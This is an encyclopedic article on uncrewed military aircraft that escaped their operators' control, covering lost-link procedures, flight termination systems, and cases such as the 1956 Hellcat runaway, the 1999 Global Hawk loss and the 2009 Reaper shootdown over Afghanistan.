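# Loss-of-control incidents of uncrewed military aircraft

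## How uncrewed aircraft are controlled and what happens when the link is lost

An uncrewed aircraft, or drone, flies with no one aboard. A remote crew, an autopilot or both steer it. Armed forces use drones as gunnery targets and for reconnaissance and attack. Operators occasionally lose control of one, meaning that it no longer does what they command, even if it is still flying stably. Well-known cases include a Hellcat target drone that flew away from its US Navy controllers in 1956 and attack drones that strayed outside the war zone in Ukraine in the 2020s.

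Most uncrewed military aircraft have autopilots that follow routes and rules people wrote before the flight or sent during it, and few carry any learning system. Unless it is broken, a drone that flies in the wrong direction is usually following an outdated instruction or an unintended command.

### The control chain

The US Air Force publishes many of its accident investigations, so its aircraft are among the best documented. Of these, the MQ-1B Predator, an armed, propeller-driven drone made by General Atomics, appears most often. It has a wingspan of 55 feet and cruises at 84 miles per hour. Its pilot and sensor operator, who handled the cameras and targeting laser, flew it from a ground control station, where consoles, computers and radios took the place of a cockpit.

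The station and the aircraft exchange signals by line-of-sight radio near the airfield and by satellite farther out. Line-of-sight radio needs an unobstructed path from a ground antenna to the aircraft. Its range is typically 70 nautical miles for the MQ-9 Reaper, the Predator's larger successor, according to the U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9—Operations Procedures* (2023).

Two crews normally share the flight. A launch crew at the airfield takes off using line-of-sight radio, checks the aircraft's systems and hands control to a mission crew, often on another continent. The mission crew flies the aircraft by satellite and hands it back for landing. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation* of a Predator that disappeared over Afghanistan in July 2011 gives the times of one such handover. The launch crew took off at 00:57 Greenwich time and passed control to the first mission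 crew seven minutes later. The flight was to last 22 hours, and the fifth crew to fly the aircraft that day was on duty when it vanished. This arrangement is changing for the Reaper, which can now take off and land automatically while a distant crew supervises by satellite.

Whichever path the signals take, they use two separate channels. The command link carries the crew's orders up to the aircraft, and the return link carries video, position and system status back down. Either can fail while the other works. A crew that loses only the return link can no longer see what the aircraft is doing, but the aircraft still responds to the controls.

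The pilot does not have to make those movements continuously, because an autopilot can hold a heading, altitude or airspeed. In the Predator, a single computer, the primary control module, ran the flight controls, engine, antenna selection and navigation equipment. The aircraft finds its position by combining satellite navigation with inertial navigation, which estimates position from measured acceleration and rotation and grows less accurate with time. The Air Force wants all of a Reaper's combined inertial and satellite units working at takeoff, and at least two working if the pilot is to continue after one fails in flight. These backups often work. About six hours into its last flight, the Predator of July 2011 reported a fault in one navigation unit, switched automatically to another, and flew normally for about 13 more hours before the link failed.

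The RQ-4 Global Hawk, a high-altitude reconnaissance jet, relies more heavily on its autopilot. Air Combat Command's *RQ-4—Operations Procedures* (2026) normally requires at least two command links in flight. It also allows pilots to change shifts only when the aircraft can fly without intervention throughout the briefing and handover, unless operations demand otherwise.

### What the aircraft does when the link goes silent

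A link is considered lost when the command link, the return link or both are interrupted for longer than a set time limit. The limit exists because radio links can drop out briefly. A limit that is too short makes the aircraft abandon its task at every dropout, while one that is too long leaves it flying for minutes with nobody in control. Civil guidance leaves room for judgement about the length. The standards agency RTCA wrote its DO-400 document for links that stay down for "an unacceptably long period of time", according to Unmanned Airspace's *RTCA publishes new guidance for UAS*.

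When the time runs out, the aircraft starts its lost-link routine, a set of instructions already on board. On the Predator, losing the command link triggered this routine, but losing only the return link did not. A crew that had lost the return link could start the routine deliberately by muting the command link. This cut the one channel that might still work, but it put an aircraft the crew could not see onto a route they knew.

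In civil airspace, an uncrewed aircraft signals a lost link to controllers through its transponder, the radio device that identifies it on their screens. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) introduced a dedicated code, 7400, with *UAS Lost Link* (2016), a notice to controllers. Some aircraft switch to it automatically, while others at that time still sent 7600, the general code for radio failure. Under the FAA's *Section 2. Beacon/ADS-B Systems*, a controller who sees 7400 looks up the aircraft's lost-link procedure and coordinates with others so the aircraft can follow it. If the aircraft departs from the procedure, the controller follows the emergency rules. Britain has since adopted the code, although the International Civil Aviation Organization had not recognised it when Flightradar24's *Squawk 7400* reported the change.

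After losing its link, the aircraft may climb or turn. Reaper units set an "Initial Lost Link Altitude" in their local procedures. Greater height helps the aircraft clear terrain and brings it into view of more distant antennas.

The aircraft then flies a stored route, which the Air Force calls the emergency mission. Its waypoints lead to a place where the aircraft can wait for a crew to regain contact, usually within radio range of the launch crew. Reaper crews check the route's status at least once an hour and redraw it to avoid bad weather, threats, high ground and restricted airspace. On the way home they delete each waypoint as the aircraft passes it, because an aircraft that loses its link may turn round and fly back to old waypoints still in its memory.

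Meanwhile the crew tries to reconnect. In July 2011 the Predator's return link failed at 19:53, and the picture on the pilot's display froze. The crew ran the lost-link checklist, which called for disabling and muting the satellite command link. At 19:56 they asked air traffic control to look for the aircraft on radar. At 20:05 they asked the launch crew to try to pick it up by line-of-sight radio. They had reason to hope this would work, because the aircraft had been circling only about 20 nautical miles from the launch crew. Nobody found it, and at 23:04, when its fuel was estimated to have run out, the Air Force declared that it had crashed.

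An aircraft that has lost its link can fly its stored routine only until its fuel runs out, and a poor routine can waste all of that fuel. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report* describes a Reaper with an electrical fault whose pilot set it to loiter over water shortly before the battery died and the link was lost. The crew had not set an emergency mission that led back to the launch crew. The aircraft circled for more than two hours and came down when it ran out of fuel. According to the investigators, setting a proper emergency mission at any point before the battery died would have saved it.

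If a Global Hawk's engine stops, its battery allows about 45 minutes of controlled flight, so planners try to keep the whole route within a 150-nautical-mile glide of an approved emergency airfield. Where no airfield is safe to use, the plan can include a termination point on unpopulated land or a ditch point at sea, away from shipping lanes and oil rigs. Crashing the aircraft there on purpose is a form of flight termination, which means deliberately ending a flight.

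### Why most lost links do no harm

Losses of communication are "a routine event, but seldom have serious consequences", according to The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!*, which reports an exception. Air Force investigators took a similar view in one Predator accident, declining to treat the failure of the return link as a significant factor because crews lost it so often.

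Crews sometimes cut the link themselves. U.S. Air Force investigators found that after a generator failed on a Reaper in December 2014, the mission crew programmed a route to an emergency launch crew and then switched off the satellite link to save the battery. The aircraft flew the route without a link until the launch crew established its own and took control. By then the battery was too weak for a safe landing, and supervisors had the aircraft ditched in the mountains.

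A period without control is tolerable because other people know where the aircraft will go. The US Navy training text *System Considerations* gives predictability as the reason every drone must have an automatic means of recovery after a lost link. At 170 knots, an aircraft travels about 57 nautical miles in twenty minutes. If nobody knows its heading, it could be anywhere in a circle of roughly 10,000 square nautical miles, whereas an aircraft that circles on the spot is still where its crew last saw it. A Predator cruising at about 73 knots would cover about 24 nautical miles in the same time.

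The effect of losing the link also depends on height, because a drone on the runway has no room to wait for the link to return, as it would at 13,000 feet. AFSOC, the Air Force's special operations command, reported that an MQ-9A crashed before liftoff in June 2021, during a takeoff in which the launch crew lost the line-of-sight downlink.

Accident reports give a skewed picture of lost links. Accident boards don't investigate when an aircraft circles for two minutes and reconnects, so almost all published cases are ones in which something else also went wrong.

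### Two meanings of "loss of control"

In aviation, "loss of control" already means a departure from controlled flight, such as a spin or a stall (when the wing no longer produces enough lift). This is different from operators losing control of a drone, and either can happen without the other. A drone that its operators can no longer control may fly straight and level for hours with no aerodynamic problem.

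In February 2016, the launch crew of a Predator lost a usable downlink, which made the flight data on their display unreliable. The command link worked throughout the sequence, and the aircraft never started its emergency mission. U.S. Air Force investigators found that the crew's own inputs rolled and yawed the aircraft to the left until it entered a spin from which it could not recover. The crew did not follow the checklist for losing the downlink above 2,000 feet, which would have had them stop trying to fly by the unreliable data.

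### Four ways operators lose control

Operators lose control in four main ways: both the link and the lost-link routine fail; the link works but the aircraft receives or executes wrong commands; the navigation is wrong or an enemy has spoofed it; or a safety mechanism activates when it should not. Some accidents combine two of these.

An uncrewed aircraft's control link and the backup routine for losing it often share a computer, a power supply and wiring, so one fault can disable both. The clearest example is a Predator lost on 7 January 2016, described in the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2017). The crew saw a burst of warnings that they had never encountered and for which the manuals had no specific procedure, and turned for home. Two or three minutes later, the command link failed. The video still worked and showed the aircraft descending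 in a slight right turn that was not part of its emergency mission.

The investigators concluded that the failure probably began in the primary control module, where a memory breakdown overloaded the processor and degraded the running code. After the warnings began, the aircraft automatically loaded its emergency mission, which the failing computer probably corrupted. The computer then reset itself, the link dropped, and the aircraft headed for a waypoint and an altitude that nobody had planned. The crew followed the checklist and muted the command link, but muting could only send the aircraft to the same mission. It hit the ground 15 to 20 minutes after the first warnings. The board thought it unlikely that the crew could have done anything, and without the wreckage General Atomics could not establish why the computer had failed.

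Fire can also cut the data link and prevent an aircraft from flying its lost-link route. In June 2015 a Predator's fuel pressure fell from 60 to 14 pounds per square inch in six seconds, and the leaking fuel ignited. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, the fire damaged the electrical system, the data link and the flight controls. The engine also stopped, so the aircraft could not fly any route.

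Several other Predators simply went silent:

- In May 2009 one lost its return link and never came back, and the board could not determine the cause, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release Predator accident report* (2009).
- On 21 August 2017 one crashed in south-eastern Turkey without attempting its emergency mission, as reported in Air Force Times' *That second Predator crash in four days back in 2017* (2019).
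- Two weeks later another lost its link at 13,000 feet. U.S. Air Force investigators noted that neither radar controllers nor a fighter in the area could detect it with certainty, either where the link had failed or near its emergency route.

General Atomics concluded that the aircraft that vanished in July 2011 had most likely suffered a single catastrophic failure that disabled the link and the flight controls together. It said that one fault in a circuit board in the primary control module, or in the cable that powered the module, could cut the link. The radar search supports this conclusion because it began three minutes after the link failed, when a Predator at cruising speed would have gone less than four nautical miles, and it found nothing. Nobody recovered the wreckage, so the explanation is inferred from the aircraft's disappearance.

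Wrong commands over a working link are harder for a crew to recognise, because the fault may lie in their own station. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2017) on a Predator lost on 8 March 2016 describes one such case. The pilot's console froze as he tried to update the emergency mission, and both links dropped. The first step of the lost-link checklist was to disable the command link, which a frozen console could not do. Twelve minutes later the crew transferred control to the sensor operator's console. Both links returned for five to seven seconds, long enough to show the aircraft flying south on its emergency mission as intended, and then the return link failed again.

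The crew assumed that the command link was down too and that the aircraft was on its way home. At about the same time, the wing's operations center telephoned to say that the satellite link station had muted the command link, which would have kept the aircraft on its emergency mission. The instructor in the control station asked for the link to be unmuted. Commands then reached the aircraft again, though the crew could not see this, and it turned back to its earlier north-westerly heading. The lever on the sensor operator's console that had controlled the camera's zoom now controlled the throttle, and it was all the way back, at idle. With the engine idling, the autopilot could hold airspeed only by descending. The aircraft probably hit the ground about 15 minutes after the switch.

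The lost-link routine worked until the crew, trying to help, overrode it. The board blamed the lack of a clear sign that the command link was live, and criticised the checklists for giving no guidance on handling the two emergencies together.

Faulty navigation can send an aircraft to the wrong place even when both links work and every command gets through. The crew's map may show the same wrong position, since it comes from the aircraft. Jamming blocks out satellite signals with noise, so the aircraft has to rely on inertial estimates, which become less accurate over time. Spoofing supplies false signals from which the receiver computes a false position, as Iran is said to have done to an American RQ-170 in 2011. The lost-link routine offers little protection, because the aircraft needs the same navigation to follow its stored route home. One-way attack drones, which fly a stored route to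 a target and explode there, often have no link through which anyone could correct the error.

Safety mechanisms also cause problems because they have to act on incomplete evidence, often only the absence of a signal. Global Hawk pilots normally select one controlling link per cockpit for taxi and takeoff. At airfields with reception dead spots, a healthy aircraft can automatically abort its takeoff, so commanders may authorise two controlling links when a single cockpit handles the takeoff. An unneeded abort on a long runway may do little harm, but a flight termination system that acts on a false signal destroys a healthy aircraft. Even so, according to the Navy's training text, a drone without redundant systems may need a termination system that is independent of everything else on board.

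## The 1956 runaway Hellcat, the 1999 Global Hawk and the flight termination command

On 16 August 1956 the US Navy lost control of a Hellcat drone near Los Angeles and could not end its flight from the ground. In 1999 a US test range accidentally destroyed a working Global Hawk by sending a flight termination signal as a test.

### The runaway Hellcat

The Navy's drone was an F6F-5K Hellcat, a propeller-driven Second World War fighter rebuilt for remote control. It was to be the target in a missile test off the California coast. Ground staff at Point Mugu, a naval air station about 50 miles from Los Angeles, checked its radio controls that morning, and it took off at 11:34. According to *The Battle of Palmdale*, a history by the X-Hunters, a team that searches for old crash sites, the controllers tried to steer the drone toward the target area but got no response. The Hellcat had been heading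 out over open ocean, but it made a climbing turn to the south-east, toward Los Angeles.

*The Battle of Palmdale* (1957), an article in Pageant magazine, says that some component of the drone's control equipment had failed, but nobody knew which. A piloted control plane, armed with machine guns in case of a runaway, accompanied the drone. Its pilot fired 200 rounds as the Hellcat swung back toward the shore, but missed. His aircraft was barely faster than the drone, and he had instructions to fire only over water. In ten years the Navy had launched more than a thousand drones without such an emergency. Neither account mentions any device on board that could have stopped the engine, either on command or when the radio signal failed.

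The Navy then called the Air Force, which sent up two F-89D Scorpion jets from a base five miles away. Each Scorpion carried 104 unguided rockets and no guns. Its crew was meant to fire the rockets in large salvos at formations of Soviet bombers, with a radar and computer controlling the shot.

The jets found the Hellcat at 30,000 feet. According to the X-Hunters, the crews already had orders to shoot it down. Pageant instead describes people in the air and on the ground deciding, once the drone had drifted over emptier country, whether to shoot or let it run out of fuel. Waiting was risky because the drone kept circling and at one point turned back toward Los Angeles, but any rockets that missed could also hit something on the ground.

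The crews set the automatic firing system to its mode for attacking in a turn, since the drone was nearly always turning, but the rockets would not fire. The X-Hunters attribute this to a design fault, while Pageant attributes it to the target's speed of about 180 miles per hour, too slow for a system built to hit jet bombers. Both explanations may be right. The crews switched to manual firing and had to aim without gun sights, which the Air Force had removed a month earlier because the automatic system seemed to make them unnecessary.

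Each jet fired 42 rockets in its first salvo, then 32, then 30, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Flightdeck Friday*, which reproduces a local newspaper's interview with the aviation historian Peter Merlin. Merlin counts no hits from the 208 rockets, though the pilots claimed one hit and one possible hit. The Air Force said the drone survived because the pilots had fired from so close that the rockets had no time to arm.

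Nobody was hurt, but the rockets started brush fires along a 25-mile stretch. The largest burned 350 acres, and another came within 100 yards of an explosives plant. Newspaper figures for the three main fires add up to about 600 acres, while Pageant reported 435, citing the Los Angeles Fire Department. In Palmdale, a piece of shrapnel broke through a front window, bounced off the ceiling and landed in a kitchen cupboard. A rocket exploded in front of a car driven by a 17-year-old with his mother beside him, and fragments punched 17 holes in the car.

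At about two o'clock the Hellcat ran out of fuel, cut through some power lines and crashed in the desert east of Palmdale. If the Air Force had not fired, the drone would probably have crashed in much the same way, but without the brush fires. As Merlin pointed out, though, the Navy could not have known that it would miss the houses. Shooting down a runaway drone remained an option long afterwards, and US fighters shot down a runaway Reaper over Afghanistan in 2009.

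### How a termination command works

A flight termination system is carried on the drone itself, so it can end a runaway flight without a fighter having to reach the drone and hit it. The system is usually meant to put the drone in what the Range Commanders Council's *Flight Safety System for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Operation* (2008), written for the US military's test ranges, calls a "zero-lift, zero-thrust condition". The drone then has no engine power and cannot glide, so it comes down close to where it was when the system acted.

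A range safety officer tracks the drone and sends a coded radio command if the officer judges that it is about to leave the area the range has cleared of people. A receiver on the aircraft, separate from the normal command link and with its own power supply, decodes the command and triggers termination, which cannot be stopped once it begins. On a missile this may mean setting off explosive charges, but on an aircraft it can be enough to stop the engine and move the control surfaces so that the aircraft spins or tumbles.

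The termination command has a separate receiver because the fault that made the drone a runaway may well be in its ordinary radio or main computer. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025) now requires at least one independent termination path on piloted aircraft converted into full-scale targets that carry an autopilot. If a remotely piloted aircraft has no autopilot, losing the link must itself make the aircraft unstable. The Hellcat instead flew on for nearly two and a half hours.

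For a long time, flight termination codes were quite simple. *Advanced Command Destruct System (ACDS) Enhanced Flight Termination System (EFTS)* (Tow, 2011) describes two common types. One used three tones in a simple sequence, much like an FM radio signal, and the other used an eleven-character pattern of tones. Neither used encryption, so a receiver could check that the tones were correct but not that they came from the right transmitter.

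A termination system can also act without a command. *Modern Beyond Line of Sight T&E with Autonomous Systems* (Agte, Santos and Marzolf, 2025) describes early designs that relied on a continuous signal from the ground. If the signal stopped for longer than a set time, the system could end the flight. This works even when the drone can no longer receive a command. But a hill or a badly placed antenna can also block the signal, and the receiver cannot identify the cause.

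A flight termination system can therefore fail by letting a runaway fly on or by destroying an aircraft that had nothing wrong with it.

### The Global Hawk and the signal from Nellis

On 29 March 1999, the second Global Hawk prototype took off from Edwards Air Force Base in California on a test flight. About 20 minutes later, at 10:14 a.m., it crashed at the China Lake naval air station, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Unmanned Global Hawk Crashes at China Lake*. The pilot of an F-16 following the drone saw it roll onto its back at 400 miles per hour and dive. Thompson's *The Pentagon Capers* reported that investigators found the drone had shut down its engine, erased its classified data and set its control surfaces to spiral into the ground.

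In all of this, the termination routine worked as designed. The aircraft was working normally when it received what NASA's *Lessons Learned* (1999) calls "the arm and destruct commands from an uninvolved range". It fell inside restricted airspace and injured nobody, but it had cost $45 million and carried the programme's only complete set of sensors.

Staff at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada sent the command while testing a termination transmitter for Global Hawk flights the following month. They did not know that a Global Hawk was already in the air. Flight International reported that ranges had to coordinate frequencies only with other ranges in the same training area, and Edwards and Nellis were in different areas.

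The Global Hawk's altitude put it within range of the signal. Over flat ground, a signal from a ground transmitter can reach an aircraft up to roughly 4.12 × √h kilometres away, where h is the aircraft's height in metres. The Global Hawk was at 41,000 feet, or about 12,500 metres, which gives a range of 460 kilometres, and the transmitter was a little over 250 kilometres away. At 3,000 metres, the range would have been about 226 kilometres, and the aircraft would have been below the horizon. Aviation Week's *Global Hawk crash* likewise cautioned testers that the risk from unencrypted signals can grow as drones fly higher.

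It is less clear how the signal got past the receiver's protections. Norris, writing in Flight International in October 1999, described a system with three tones. Losing the first made the aircraft return and land, the second armed the termination system, and the third kept the armed system from activating. According to Norris, the Global Hawk was banking when the Nellis signal arrived, and the turn briefly cut off the signal that should have protected it. AP (1999) reported a simpler explanation from the accident board, that the aircraft flew so high that it lost the signal from Edwards and picked up the next strongest. Neither account fits well with a finding that Flight International reported after the investigation, that no termination transmitter at Edwards was operating during the flight. If that is correct, there was no termination signal from Edwards for the aircraft to lose.

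An Air Force spokesman told AP that nobody was to blame for the accident. The accident report, however, found that the manufacturer, Ryan Aeronautical, had not followed the procedure for giving notice of the flight, a repeat of one the team had abandoned three days earlier. Some people in the programme replied that Ryan had informed the right office at Edwards, where the person who normally coordinated frequencies was on leave that day.

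The Air Force changed its procedures and the Global Hawk's termination arrangements. *Enhanced Flight Termination System (EFTS)* (Tow and Arce, 2008) recounts that the loss also helped to start a programme for encrypted termination commands. Pressure for the programme grew after a second accident in November 2001. According to NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2001), an inadvertent command destroyed an Army missile about 55 seconds into its flight. The new system, which first flew with production equipment in July 2010, replaced the tones with encrypted digital messages. Encryption blocks stray signals and commands from unauthorised senders, but it would have saved the Global Hawk only if Edwards and Nellis had used different keys, since the Nellis team was preparing to fly the same type of aircraft.

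### The Predator that ended its own flight

A Predator crashed north-east of Joint Base Balad, Iraq, on 22 February 2009 after it started a stored termination routine without a command. According to Air Combat Command's *Officials release MQ-1B Predator accident report* (2009), an electrical failure in the primary control module had cut off all its communications. The routine stopped the engine and put the aircraft into a spin from which it could not recover. The crash injured nobody and cost the Air Force $4.456 million.

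It is unclear whether the routine was the right response. Air Combat Command's summary does not explain why the aircraft did not fly its emergency mission instead. If the module could still have steered the aircraft home, the routine caused an unnecessary loss. But the module ran the flight controls and had just suffered an electrical failure, so it might not have steered reliably. In January 2016, a Predator with a faulty module headed for a waypoint that nobody had planned.

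Termination at least brought the aircraft down soon after the fault. By contrast, no one had found a crash site for the Predator that lost contact that May by the time Air Combat Command reported on it in September.

### How sensitive should the trigger be?

An automatic trigger that acts sooner stops more runaways and destroys more healthy aircraft. The numbers in the following example are invented.

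Suppose a range makes 10,000 drone flights and 10 of them turn into runaways, which is close to the Navy's record up to 1956. Each drone costs $5 million. The range can set the trigger to destroy a drone after either 30 seconds or five minutes without a signal. At 30 seconds, it stops 9 of the 10 runaways but also destroys 20 healthy drones whose signal would have come back. At five minutes, it stops 6 runaways and destroys 2 healthy drones.

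Although the 30-second setting leaves 99.8% of healthy flights alone, it destroys more than two healthy drones for every runaway it stops, because healthy flights are so much more common than runaways.

Compared with the five-minute setting, it stops 3 more runaways and destroys 18 more healthy drones. If a runaway always ends in a crash, stopping one prevents only the difference between the harm it would have done later and the harm it does by falling now. The harm from a false termination is the loss of the drone plus the damage to whatever it hits.

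| Where the drone is flying | Harm if it falls at once | Average harm if it runs away | Saved by stopping 3 more runaways | Cost of 18 more false terminations | Better setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty range next to a city | $0 | $50 million | $150 million | $90 million | 30 seconds |
| Empty range in a large desert | $0 | $1 million | $3 million | $90 million | 5 minutes |
| Over a city | $50 million | $50 million | $0 | $990 million | 5 minutes |

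With these detection rates, the shorter setting is better only if R > 6A + 7T, where R is the average harm from a runaway, A is the price of the aircraft and T is the harm it does by falling immediately. The right setting therefore depends on what is below the drone and what it could reach. In the third row, the range would be better off with no automatic trigger, because termination drops the drone on the people it is meant to protect.

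The Hellcat is one of the strongest cases for a sensitive trigger. It had open sea below it and a large city within range, and the Navy was about to fire a missile at it anyway, so a false termination would have done little more than spoil a test. The case is weaker for a $45 million Global Hawk over an empty range. At that price, the formula justifies the 30-second setting only if the average runaway would do more than $270 million of harm.

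Range rules put protecting the public ahead of saving the aircraft. The Range Commanders Council's 2025 standard generally forbids any single fault that could stop the termination system from working. It allows single faults that could trigger the system accidentally, provided they endanger nobody and the aircraft's operator formally accepts the risk. That allowance is unsuitable when people are on board, and NASA (2023) warned that termination units developed for uncrewed vehicles lacked the protection against accidental activation that a crewed launch needs.

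For tests over unpopulated land, the range can focus on keeping the drone inside the boundary. Elsewhere, the Range Commanders Council's *Range Safety Criteria for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2018) limits expected casualties to less than one per million flight hours and calls for routes that avoid crowded places. A drone that may fly over towns needs a safer response to trouble than crashing. The council's 2008 study examined sending the drone home or having it circle a chosen point while its crew worked on the problem.

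Those orders have to reach a drone far beyond the horizon, so the council's researchers tried the Iridium satellite network. They successfully sent termination and other commands from Edwards to a drone flying over Maryland. But in more than 103 hours of link tests, the connection was available only 96.6% of the time, short of the required 99.9%, and some commands arrived up to four seconds late.

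Agte and colleagues describe newer termination units that need no ground signal. These units compare the vehicle's position with boundaries stored before launch and decide on board whether to end the flight. NASA and the US Space Force already use them on space launches, but the other US services had not adopted them by late 2025. A stray command like the one from Nellis could not trigger such a unit, but a wrong position might, so the designs check several satellite receivers against inertial sensors.

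## The Reaper shot down by US fighters over Afghanistan in 2009

In September 2009 a piloted US Air Force fighter shot down one of the service's own drones, an armed MQ-9 Reaper that had stopped responding to its crew and was flying toward Tajikistan. The military had also had to send piloted aircraft after the Hellcat in 1956, but they failed to hit it.

### The shootdown

U.S. Air Forces Central announced the loss on 13 September, the day it happened, in a short statement titled *Reaper Crashes in Afghanistan* (2009). The Reaper was flying a combat mission when its crew lost "positive control", meaning they could no longer connect to it and send it commands. It stayed on a course that would have taken it out of Afghan airspace. A piloted Air Force aircraft then "took proactive measures to down the MQ-9" over a remote part of northern Afghanistan, and the drone hit a mountainside at about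 5:30 a.m. Kabul time. The Air Force had no reports of injured civilians or damaged property.

"Proactive measures" could mean several things, and three days later StrategyPage's *The Reaper Got Reaped By A U.S. Jet* (2009) still listed a missile, cannon fire and turbulence from a jet passing very close as possibilities. It also put the crash in the wrong part of the country. Harwood, in *USAF Shoots Down Out-of-Control Reaper Over Northern Afghanistan*, reported that an F-15E Strike Eagle, a two-seat fighter-bomber, had fired a single Sidewinder, a short-range heat-seeking missile. Axe (2009), in *Chopper-Bombing Drone-Killer*, identified the jet as tail number 89-0487, then flying from Bagram, north of Kabul. By October it had a small Sidewinder painted under the canopy, next to a star for an Iraqi helicopter it had destroyed with a laser-guided bomb in the 1991 Gulf War.

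The fullest account came in July 2010, when the website WikiLeaks released some 92,000 classified US military reports from the war, which The New York Times had received several weeks earlier. According to Chivers, Gall and colleagues, in *View Is Bleaker Than Official Portrayal of War in Afghanistan*, the Reaper was of a type equipped with Hellfire missiles and 500-pound bombs, and it had lost its satellite link to a pilot at a base in the United States. The pilot repeatedly tried to regain control. As a last resort, commanders ordered an F-15E to shoot the drone down over an unpopulated area chosen by ground controllers. The missile destroyed the engine. The satellite link then returned, too late to save the aircraft, and the crew steered it into a mountainside.

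The official statement is consistent with the Times's account but omits most of it. Harwood, however, wrote that the missile caused the crash. According to the Times, the crew had regained control by the end, but without an engine they could decide only where the aircraft would hit.

### What the public record lacks

It is well established that the Reaper flew toward the border, that a US fighter fired a missile at it, and that it crashed into a mountainside. The claim that the link returned depends on the Times article. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010) repeats the claim but credits the Times.

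The log entry behind that article does not seem to be readily available. Drone Wars, a British group that keeps a database of military drone crashes, cites leaked logs for losses on 4 and 14 September 2009 but only a press report for the Reaper. The entry may be hard to find partly because of its date. Many of the logs use Greenwich time, in which the Reaper crashed at about 1:00 a.m., so an entry about the start of the emergency could be dated the previous day.

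The entry might not explain much anyway. In a reading guide to the archive, WikiLeaks warned that units kept their reports to the minimum and might omit circumstances that would completely change an event's meaning. *The Afghanistan War, WikiLeaked* (Shachtman, 2010) gives an example from Helmand in August 2009. The log of a firefight records that Marines chased insurgents and killed one, but not that a Marine sniper team had started the fight with a surprise attack. A log about a runaway drone could also omit what the crew tried or which warnings they saw.

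The U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan* said a board would investigate the crash, but no report from the board appears to be public. The Air Force did publish its findings on a Predator that crashed in Afghanistan nine days before the Reaper. Of the 26 entries for 2009 in the Drone Wars database, eight cite an Air Force investigation, and the Reaper's is the only one that relies on a press report alone. The database also lists a Reaper accident that year at a classified location, which could be the same aircraft entered twice.

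Nick Turse examined Air Force files on more than 70 serious drone accidents for an article in Guernica and found that the Air Force had left the shootdown out of its accident statistics. It may have classed the loss as a deliberate act, though that is a guess. The Air Force's spokesman, Captain Frank Hartnett, had described the shootdown to Harwood as the first Reaper crash "due to loss of control".

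### Why it kept flying toward the border

Hartnett declined to speculate about the cause. Whatever broke the link, the Reaper's lost-link routine should have made it circle or fly home, as Popular Science's *Air Force Shoots Down Runaway Drone Over Afghanistan* (2009) pointed out. Evidently the aircraft either failed to circle or fly home, or did so in the wrong place.

The crew may not have loaded a usable route, or the route may have contained old waypoints. The aircraft may not have detected that it had lost its link. On the Predator, losing only the return link did not start the lost-link routine, and if the Reaper behaved the same way, its autopilot would have held the last heading. The computer that was supposed to fly the route may also have malfunctioned, as probably happened on the Predator lost in January 2016.

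If the Times account is right, the crew could steer the aircraft after the missile hit, so its radio, flight computer and control surfaces must have been working by then. This suggests that a temporary fault, rather than permanent damage, caused the loss of control. The fault could have been on the aircraft, in the satellite connection or in the crew's station.

The link came back just after the missile struck. This may have been a coincidence, since the crew had been trying to reconnect all along. A Reaper's engine also drives its generator, so destroying the engine would have switched the electronics to battery power, which might have restarted something that had frozen. A change in the aircraft's attitude could also have given its satellite antenna a better view. Nothing in the published accounts supports one of these explanations over the others.

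Accounts disagree about where the trouble began. Chivers and colleagues write that the Reaper went astray over southern Afghanistan and crashed in Badakhshan, a province in the far north-east roughly 700 kilometres from Kandahar, the main city of the south. At about 300 kilometres per hour, the cruising speed StrategyPage gives, a Reaper would need more than two hours to cover that distance. A long, steady flight would fit an autopilot holding its last heading. Harwood, however, writes that the Air Force lost control over northern Afghanistan, in which case the emergency may have lasted only minutes.

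### Shooting it down or waiting

Commanders had to decide whether to shoot the Reaper down while it was still flying normally and its crew might still regain control. Hartnett said in Smithsonian magazine's *Robot airplane goes AWOL, gets shot down* that they gave the order only after every attempt to regain control had failed.

If US forces had not shot it down, the Reaper could have flown into Tajikistan and crashed wherever its fuel ran out, possibly with its weapons still on board. US forces would have had to enter Tajikistan to guard the wreck, and an F-15E following the drone across the border would have made a second incursion. Crews could erase a Reaper's data by remote command, but Popular Science noted that the command might not get through when the link was down. On the Afghan side, controllers could choose empty ground for the crash, and US forces could reach or bomb the wreckage.

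American commanders had already chosen to destroy drones rather than let someone else find them. Turse describes a Predator whose engine failed in January 2007 somewhere in the region that includes Iraq and Afghanistan. Its pilot was gliding it toward an unpopulated area when headquarters told him to crash it deliberately, because troops could not reach it quickly and it carried two Hellfires and classified equipment. That November, jets destroyed the wreckage of a Predator that had crashed in Iraq. The U.S. Air Force reported that ground forces also destroyed the remains of the Predator lost on 4 September 2009, which had been carrying a Hellfire. The Reaper, by contrast, was still flying, and Smithsonian magazine called it the first time a pilot had needed to shoot down an errant drone.

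A device on board that could end the flight might have made the fighter unnecessary. Popular Science wrote that drones of the time had no remote-kill or self-destruct mechanism, which was not quite true of the Predator. The Predator that crashed near Balad in February 2009 had ended its own flight under a stored routine, though Air Combat Command did not publish that finding until October, after the Popular Science article had appeared. If the Reaper had a similar routine, it did not end the flight. One advantage of a fighter over an automatic trigger was that people could look at the ground below and decide when to fire.

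The expected cost of shooting down the Reaper was less than its $13 million value, because the Air Force would have lost the aircraft anyway if the control link had not returned. If commanders had estimated a one-in-ten chance of the link returning before the Reaper reached the border, for example, the expected cost would have been $1.3 million. They had to weigh that cost against the harm of an armed American aircraft coming down in Tajikistan.

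The link's later return does not show that the F-15E fired too soon. The commanders had no way of knowing that the link would return, and if the missile strike itself somehow restored it, waiting would not have helped.

Commanders also had less time to decide than the drone would take to reach the border. At 300 kilometres per hour, a Reaper covers five kilometres a minute. If the fighter needed 15 minutes to take off and another 20 to catch up (both figures are invented), the drone would travel 175 kilometres before the fighter reached it. Commanders therefore had to send the jet long before they could be sure of needing it. They could always recall it, and sending it early let them postpone the decision to fire.

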